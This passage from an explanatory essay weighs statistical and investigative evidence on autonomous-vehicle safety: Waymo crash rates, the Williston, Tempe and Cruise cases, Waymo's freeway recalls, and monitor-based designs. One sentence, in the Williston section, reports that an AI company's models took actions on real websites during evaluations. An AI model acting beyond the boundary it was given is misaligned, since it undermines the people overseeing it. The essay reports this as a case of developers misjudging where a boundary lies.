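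| The vehicle crashes less than once per million miles | The chance of a crash in each kind of situation tested | How often each situation occurs, and evidence that the list and the simulator omit little |

Controlled tests are therefore most useful for rejecting a bad release before it reaches the public. They can also raise the prior confidence used in the Bayesian methods, but a developer can't treat a simulated crash rate as one measured in a fleet.

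Estimating risk from simulation and track tests requires road data on how often each situation occurs, which can vary greatly between cities. Waymo drove test vehicles in both San Francisco and Chandler and found that they were 50 times as likely to meet a crowd of more than 20 pedestrians in San Francisco. A developer that measured its car's response to crowds perfectly, but weighted the results by how often crowds occur in Chandler, would underestimate the risk from crowds in San Francisco by a factor of 50.

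## What the records of deployed systems show

Waymo is the only company to have published enough driverless road data for a close comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, it counted 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on comparable roads.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
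|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99%) |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets are calculated from the counts. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo had 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so any doubt has to concern how Waymo makes the comparison.

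Waymo's reported crash reductions have changed little as its fleet has grown. A peer-reviewed comparison published in 2025 by Waymo's researchers, Kusano and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo put that reduction at 92 per cent at 170.7 million miles, and Waymo (2026) put it at 94 per cent at 220 million. The reduction in injury crashes was 82 per cent at both of those later totals. Each total includes all the earlier miles, so some steadiness is to be expected.

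### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports that NHTSA has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers seldom report such minor collisions to the police, so comparing all of Waymo's crashes with police-reported human crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is.

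Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments. It counts a crash if anyone involved was hurt, including people outside the Waymo car, regardless of fault. Towing is a poor measure of severity because operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 791 crashes across all operators in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

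The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded injury rate by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent below it, instead of 82 per cent. Waymo makes no such adjustment to the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries.

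The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, the police record one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's crash rate is calculated like each driver's, from its own miles and crashed cars. Comparing that rate with the police figure here would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look twice as dangerous.

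Waymo then weights the benchmark by where its cars drive in each city, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. The results for injury crashes differ widely between cities.

| Area | Million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
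| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does, so the differences in percentage reduction come mostly from the benchmark. San Francisco has the largest reduction because its benchmark is the highest, even though Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per mile there than in Phoenix.

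The comparison doesn't adjust for every difference. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in it. Waymo's September 2025 data files are also labeled with a 2022 benchmark, according to the release notes (Waymo, 2025), so the comparison could be slightly out of date if human driving has changed since then.

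The benchmark covers only surface streets, and Waymo describes its freeway mileage as too limited to analyse separately. Any freeway driving in the 271.3 million miles would be too little to change the overall result much. But the comparison provides no evidence that the cars are safe on freeways, which California barred them from in November 2026.

### An independent estimate

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the same federal crash reports but selected the crashes differently. The researchers read the description of each incident and, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

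Of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles on public roads between 2021 and 2024, 159 were judged definitely or possibly reportable. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of these, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 60 to 75 per cent.

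This supports Waymo's main conclusion without relying on an estimate of unreported human crashes. The two analyses differ much more about San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found only 35 per cent fewer crashes, partly because they counted crashes of every severity. For injury crashes alone, their figures give a reduction of about 76 per cent, based on just five Waymo crashes.

The choice of area also affects the comparison. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo then drove mainly in the city itself. Their human rate was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Dividing it by 0.68, as Waymo does, raises it to about 1.9, which is less than a third of Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. Against 1.9, Waymo's current San Francisco rate would be about 64 per cent lower instead of 90 per cent. Waymo's benchmark is probably better suited to the dense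 city streets where it drives, but the size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on how the benchmark weights those streets.

In both analyses, Waymo's cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead. Teoh and colleagues counted two such crashes involving two vehicles, a rate per mile 91 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Jang checked the pattern across all operators without relying on the companies' descriptions of the crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. Among human drivers the two are equally common, because every rear-end crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit.

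The IIHS sample of 50 million miles was too small to answer some other questions, including whether the cars crash with cyclists less often than human drivers do. It included three such crashes, and the ratio to the human rate could have been anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger record has nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark. That is enough data to show a lower rate, at least for crashes that cause injuries.

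### What 271 million miles show about deaths

At least two people have died in crashes involving these cars, so the upper limit on their fatal crash rate is higher than the figure of about 1.1 per 100 million miles that the rule of three would give if nobody had died.

On 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco with another car behind it. An SUV hit them at high speed, causing a six-car pile-up that killed one person, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park and was thrown into the path of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Neither account suggests that the Waymo was mainly to blame. Both crashes still belong in Waymo's crash count,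 because the figures for human drivers also include those who were not at fault.

Waymo's vehicles had probably been in two fatal crashes in total through June 2026, and at most three, since the company's figures imply only three crashes with a serious injury or a death. Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95 per cent upper limit of 2.3.

The IIHS data provide a better human rate for comparison than the national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used. Between 2021 and 2024, people drove 222 billion miles on surface streets in Waymo's areas, and 4,895 drivers were in fatal crashes, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national figure partly because it counts drivers instead of deaths, so a fatal crash between two cars counts twice.

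At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove, while Waymo's cars were in two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had two or fewer fatal crashes about 6 per cent of the time, so the evidence falls just short of the usual 95 per cent standard. If the true count is three, the chance of such a fleet having three or fewer is 15 per cent.

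The human rate is also uncertain. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Fatal crashes are usually rarer on slow streets, though Waymo's districts may also have more pedestrians. If the right human rate were 1.5 per 100 million miles, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 23 per cent chance of two or fewer fatal crashes.

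With two fatal crashes and the rate of 2.2, Waymo would meet the standard at about 286 million miles, less than a month's driving beyond the June total. A third fatal crash would raise the distance to about 352 million. A man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). That crash falls outside the comparison's period and five areas, but it shows how easily a single event could change the result.

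Waymo says its vehicles have driven too few miles to give a statistically significant result for deaths alone, and it includes deaths in its category of serious injuries or worse. The 95 per cent reduction in that category makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't prove it.

### Trusting the company's numbers

Waymo counts the miles, files the crash reports and carries out the main analysis. No national rule requires operators to publish their mileage, and outsiders can't easily check it. But a modest error wouldn't be enough to raise Waymo's injury rate to the benchmark. That would require its cars to have driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million, or Waymo to have left out more than 800 injury crashes that the law required it to report.

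Waymo lets anyone download its crash list, mileage by location and benchmark data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* reports that Timothy Lee of Understanding AI saw "nothing obvious" missing from the released statistics. Lee's team reviews the crash reports and has occasionally found errors. He agreed that it would be better if outsiders did more of the analysis. Waymo's decision in October 2024 to start counting injuries of unknown severity is some evidence of good faith, because it made the company's record look worse.

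Outside researchers rely on crash descriptions that the companies write. Jang used a language model to determine from these descriptions which vehicle hit the other. Contact data showed that the automated vehicle hit the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang attributes this to how operators frame events. The IIHS researchers read the same kind of text, so their judgements about who hit whom could be skewed in the same direction, though people may be harder to mislead.

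### Old software, empty cars and average drivers

Waymo's total combines miles from every software version that has carried passengers, so it is open to Koopman's objection that each update could invalidate earlier experience. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, that researchers routinely group several versions when they study safety features such as automatic braking, and that splitting the data would make the results less certain. It uses its safety case rather than the crash record to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

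The published totals allow a rough check on whether newer software is performing much worse than older software. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, the fleet drove about 50 million miles, and its cumulative count of injury crashes rose from roughly 155 to 183. Those 28 new crashes are about 83 per cent fewer than the 162 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance, so there was no large deterioration. A single quarter is too short to show much about deaths.

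The count of serious injuries did not rise in those three months, while the benchmark predicts an increase of about eight. The count may be too low, because Waymo needs a police report to confirm a serious injury and marks a case as unknown until it gets one. Serious injuries from the latest crashes are therefore the most likely to be missing.

In Jang's data, 52 per cent of driverless vehicles in crashes had no passengers. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in the driving. Injuries occurred in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes, compared with 66 per cent of crashes with human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about two-fifths of the gap.

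Waymo answers that an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82 per cent. This is the most convincing of Waymo's results, because it avoids the problem of empty cars and involves no adjustment for unreported human crashes.

The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't make a fleet "safe". A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but the crash rate of such drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent car models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference,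 though the comparison doesn't separate out impaired drivers.

Some critics look at city totals instead. *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (Streetsblog NYC, 2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco went from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. Chance alone typically makes two such counts differ by about 76, so a rise of 11 is no evidence that Waymo failed to help. The totals do show that a safer fleet has not yet made the city's streets noticeably safer. A robotaxi trip that replaces a bus trip rather than a car trip can even increase the number of crashes.

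### Harm without a collision

Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. Police data on human drivers are based on the same rule, so the two counts are consistent, but the rule can leave out harm that a driverless car causes by stopping in the wrong place.

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. Two minutes later, an SUV joined the freeway, tried to get round the Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would not count against it in the comparison.

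Understanding AI found this case among 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Where the Waymo's behaviour may have contributed, it was nearly always too cautious, such as stopping where a human driver would have kept going. A human driver who stops in a freeway lane can also cause a crash without touching another vehicle. The comparison would be unfair only if driverless cars did this more often, and neither set of records is enough to determine whether they do.

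Other harms involve no crash. DeLatte (2026) reported in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews on their way to a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building, and a deputy constable had to drive it out of the way. A regulator that looked only at injury rates would miss the delay, even if someone died because of it.

### Operators with thinner records

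Waymo's results are weak evidence about the safety of other companies' cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles and human Uber drivers had 15.5, while Cruise, a rival company, had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 once it began commercial service. Both Cruise rates were more than four times Waymo's, although they rest on fewer than 50 crashes in all. All of these rates include minor bumps.

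Tesla's record is much harder to judge. The company reported two injury crashes in July 2025, then none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. But it redacts nearly all the important details from its crash reports, including the description of what happened. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only operator that volunteers its driverless mileage.

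Tesla's count of zero injury crashes since August is hard to interpret without the mileage. Waymo's benchmark for average human drivers in Austin, where Tesla runs its service, is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have a 72 per cent chance of no injury crashes in 100,000 miles, but only a 4 per cent chance in a million. Tesla's record would therefore be good evidence that its cars were safer if they had driven a million miles, though any miles driven with a safety driver aboard would weaken that conclusion.

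Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had completed more than 118 million driverless miles. The Chinese government doesn't publish crash data, so outsiders can't use that mileage to calculate a crash rate.

US data are in some ways becoming less complete. Since June 2025, NHTSA has required reports of crashes without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle struck something, or no other vehicle was involved. This reduces companies' paperwork for minor damage, but the data now cover some kinds of minor crash more fully than others, and Waymo has stopped comparing its rate of minor-damage crashes with that of human drivers. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report its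 mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised operation.

### A hospital model that few had checked

Epic, which sells electronic medical record systems, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a learned model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was in wide use before anyone outside the company had tested it thoroughly. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

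The Michigan team measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. It found 63 per cent, whereas Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. At the alert threshold the team tested, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had the condition.

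Years of use in hundreds of hospitals had not made this obvious, because the model's errors are much harder to see than a crash. When the model misses a case of sepsis, a doctor may recognise it anyway, and if the patient dies, the illness looks like the cause. Nobody has to report the miss to a regulator. A hospital learns the failure rate only if someone compares past alerts with the diagnoses in the records.

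A model that works well at one hospital may not work well at another. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study models that predict which patients will die in hospital. Moving a model trained at community hospitals to academic ones harmed its performance, but moving one in the other direction did not. Covid-19 also changed the patients, and updating the model when the data shifted improved its predictions. A hospital that buys such a model therefore needs to test it on its own patients and keep testing it, much as Waymo publishes a separate crash rate for each city and updates it every few months.

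## Accidents and withdrawals in which the limits or the evidence failed

The argument from operating limits and road experience has four steps: the system operates under stated conditions, its record there is good, future operation will be similar, and so the system is acceptably safe. Accident investigators can check these steps against vehicle logs and company records that outsiders seldom see.

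### Williston: a limit that only the manual stated

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove underneath a lorry turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, published its findings on the crash near Williston in 2017. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering on limited-access highways, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps. The road near Williston had junctions, and Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect vehicles crossing its path, but the driver could still switch it on there. During the 37 minutes Autopilot was in use, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in all.

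The first step of the argument failed here because nothing kept the system within its intended conditions. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for not giving way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. It also said that Tesla's design had allowed the driver's long inattention and the system's use on an unsuitable road. It recommended safeguards that confine such systems to their intended conditions.

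Tesla said this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one every 94 million miles for all US vehicles. But one death in 130 million miles is compatible with a rate of up to 3.6 per 100 million miles, more than three times the national figure. Tesla also didn't separate miles on limited-access highways from miles on roads with junctions, so its total can't be used to judge how Autopilot performed on a road like this one.

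In March 2019, another Tesla driver using Autopilot died when the car hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB again criticised Tesla for not limiting where the system could run. Tesla had told investigators that such limits didn't apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where to use it. A company that takes that view can't also rely on the limits as evidence of safety.

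Developers can also be wrong about where a boundary lies. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had acted on real websites, including during evaluations.

### Tempe: a record that depended on the safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any marked crossing. The car was on a road where Uber meant to test it. The NTSB found in its 2019 report that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 44 mph, the car was then about 110 metres from her. With one second to react and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in 47 metres.

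The software could classify something as a pedestrian only near a marked crossing. It kept changing Herzberg's label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded its record of her earlier movements with each change, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second, to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to step in.

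The safety driver had been looking at a phone on and off throughout the trip, and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had originally put two people in each car but later removed one. It filmed its drivers but rarely checked the footage. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the test software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided a collision in 17 of them.

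I would place this failure mainly in the second step, although the NTSB doesn't use the four-step scheme. Uber's test miles were evidence about the software working with an attentive driver. Nobody was measuring the drivers' attention, so the record couldn't show how the software and driver would perform together on a night when the driver was watching a screen. Strauß and colleagues had the same worry about the operator of the Continental shuttle.

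The crash also showed that Uber's list of hazards left out people crossing the road away from marked crossings. People often do this, and engineers could have identified the hazard by briefly watching a city street.

### San Francisco: what a driverless car did after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

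The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise, with the engineering firm Exponent, and published its report in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian. Pulling out of traffic is reasonable after a minor side impact but dangerous when someone is under the car. An attentive human driver would have known that something was badly wrong and stayed put.

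Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated in its filing that, without a software change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had by then driven about 5 million miles with no one at the wheel. At those rates, the chance of driving that far without such a collision is between 61 and 95 per cent. The fourth step therefore failed even if one accepted the first three, because the record was too short to provide evidence about such a rare collision.

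A count of crashes would also have hidden the dragging, because it would show only one injury crash that a human driver started, much like many others in the fleet's records. The dragging appears only in a description of the event, which Cruise was slow to give.

The day after the crash, Cruise staff showed regulators a video but did not tell them that the car had dragged the pedestrian, which more than 100 employees already knew. Connection problems made the video hard to follow. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. It later admitted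 in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

This part of the case again concerns the second step. A driving record with few failures is good evidence only if the company is willing to report its failures.

### Waymo moves onto freeways

Waymo had a much stronger record than these companies when it began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. By then it had driven autonomously on freeways for years, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that, before the latest pause, Waymo allowed freeway driving in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

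Under the same braking assumptions as in the Tempe calculation, a car needs 20 metres to stop from 25 mph and 89 metres from 65 mph. Freeways therefore require much longer stopping distances, although they are easier in some ways because they have no junctions, parked cars or children stepping out between them. Road crews also work on foot in lanes that normally carry traffic at 65 mph, protected only by a row of cones.

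In Phoenix on 11 April 2026, a Waymo vehicle drove past a ramp-closure sign into planned freeway roadworks, and five more did so on 19 April, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its operation more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven Waymo vehicles in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver.

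The filing attributes the Bay Area incursions to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A better cone detector wouldn't fix the second problem, because a car might detect every cone and still drive between them to avoid something it judged more dangerous.

The remedy addressed both causes. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, slowed the car when it might be inside one and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had strayed into a construction zone. According to NHTSA's record, the company began installing the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July, according to Sataua.

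### The failures return

Waymo vehicles entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo said none of these events involved a collision or injury.

| | Before the June software | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 April to 18 May | 1 October to 9 November |
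| Incursions listed | 13 | 11 |
| Most on one day | 7 | At least 3 |
| Vehicles recalled | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Remedy | New software and operating procedures | No driverless freeway trips until Waymo has a fix |

The counts are similar, but the new software may still have helped. Waymo restricted its freeway driving for part of the first period, and it hasn't published how many closures its cars passed in either period. The software might, for example, have halved the failure rate while the cars met twice as many closures. The second column does show that the fix was not good enough to support unrestricted service.

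Two events drew the most attention. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and a video of it spread widely online, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Rivers reported that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it there.

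On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless vehicles on California freeways under either its deployment permit or its driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said Waymo vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. A DMV spokesperson stressed that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions of May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

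The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then confirmed that it had also paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets, though it kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. City service continued. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before California will lift the ban, and that the DMV set no timetable for deciding.

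Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One was for closed freeway lanes, and the other was for places where a person directs traffic, because cars had not stayed stopped when police signalled by hand. Each recall appears to cover Waymo's whole driverless fleet. Rivers reported that Waymo had fixed the hand-signal problem with new software before filing the recall, but was still working on the closed-lane problem on 30 November.

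### Why the city record gave no warning

The third step of the argument failed twice in this case. Waymo's experience before the launch did not prepare its cars for the closures they encountered in service, and its tests of the June software did not predict how that software would perform in the autumn.

None of this contradicts the company's low rate of injury crashes on city streets, because that rate doesn't include cases where a car drives through a work zone at speed without hitting anyone.

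Even an overall crash rate that included freeways could hide a serious problem there. Suppose freeways made up 2 per cent of Waymo's miles, and its cars had ten times as many injury crashes per mile there as in cities. The overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.79 per million miles, still 79 per cent below the city benchmark.

The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the incursions were safe. Even if each of the 11 autumn incursions had independently carried a 24 per cent chance of a collision, there would have been a 5 per cent chance of no collisions. The DMV was right to treat an incursion as a failure without waiting for a car to hit a worker.

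The incursions were also clustered, with all 13 in the spring happening on three days. If hundreds of Waymos pass one well-marked closure correctly in a week, that may be evidence about little more than that closure, as with the shuttle that keeps passing the same parked cars.

Several of Waymo's other recalls also involve a temporary change to the normal rules or condition of a road:

- In December 2025 it recalled software that could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).
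- In May 2026 it recalled vehicles that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

A ramp-closure sign, a police officer's raised hand and a school bus's stop arm all override what the road normally allows. Human drivers mostly obey these signals, and disobeying one usually causes no crash, so a fleet could handle them badly for a long time before its crash rate rose. This is my interpretation of a handful of recalls, which are too few to prove it.

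Operating limits did work as a remedy. Waymo responded to the flooding problem in the interim by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). It responded to the closed lanes by leaving the freeways. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce with a map, but a rule against entering closed freeway lanes is much harder to enforce because road crews can close a lane overnight, and the car then has to recognise the cones, which is the ability in doubt.

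### What case reports cannot show

Investigators' reports cover how a failure happened but not how often such failures occur. Waymo called its incidents "largely isolated", Potter reported, and whether that is fair depends on whether they are counted per freeway trip or per lane closure encountered. The company gives more than half a million rides a week. Suppose one ride in 20 used a freeway, and one freeway ride in 1,000 met a closed lane. In the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, the cars would have made about 143,000 freeway trips and met about 143 closures. Eleven incursions would then be one per 13,000 trips, which sounds rare, or one per 13 closures, which is alarming. Waymo could settle the question by publishing its totals for freeway trips and closures encountered.

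These cases also include only failures. The NTSB investigated the Williston and Tempe crashes because people had died. It had no reason to investigate drivers who used Autopilot on similar roads without crashing, or test operators who looked up from a phone in time. Readers therefore cannot work out from its reports what share of operating limits fail, or whether safety drivers prevent more crashes than they miss. They also cannot conclude that Uber's weak safety management made a crash more likely than at other companies, because investigators did not examine companies without a fatal crash in the same depth.

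Publicity also affects the selection. The attempt to pass the Highway Patrol became famous because someone filmed it. A similar mistake on an empty road might be recorded only in the company's logs. A company that reports such events fully will also look worse than one that doesn't.

Hindsight makes the missing safeguard look more obvious than it was. After the Tempe crash, the danger of a one-second delay in braking was obvious, but Uber had added the delay because braking hard for obstacles that weren't there was also dangerous. An investigator who knows which danger killed someone can easily underrate the other.

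The Californian ban protects road crews from Waymo's cars, but some passengers will now make the same freeway trips with human drivers, who also crash and hit road workers. If Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per freeway mile than those drivers, the ban could increase total injuries. The incident reports aren't enough to show whether Waymo's rate is lower, and Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a reliable comparison.

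## Monitors, backup systems and formal proof

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had a Volvo emergency-braking system that might have saved her, but Uber had switched it off. Some proposals would make a separate safeguard like this central to the safety case, so that safety depends less on a neural network that nobody can fully check.

### One decision through three channels

A common design divides the work between a main channel, a checker and a fallback. The main channel contains the learned software and proposes each manoeuvre. The checker approves or rejects the proposal, and if it rejects it, the fallback brings the vehicle to a safe stop.

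Suppose a car approaches a brown object on the road at 50 km/h, an example adapted from *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024).

1. The main channel classifies the object as an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it.
2. The checker has simpler perception of its own. It doesn't identify the object, but treats anything in the lane as an obstruction and draws a safety margin around it.
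3. The planned path crosses that margin, so the checker rejects the plan.
4. The fallback brakes until the car stops.

If the box is empty, the stop was needless. If it contains a bag of cement, the checker has prevented a crash.

The car has to start braking early enough to stop before it reaches the box. With one second to react and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it needs 28 metres to stop. If the checker rejects the plan at least 46 metres from the box, the car can brake at a gentler 3 metres per second squared, which gives the driver behind more time to respond. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) treats acting early enough as a general requirement for monitors in safety-critical systems.

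How a vehicle stops after a fault also affects safety, according to research cited in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026). The Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, which is usually safe after a minor collision.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's case for safeguards

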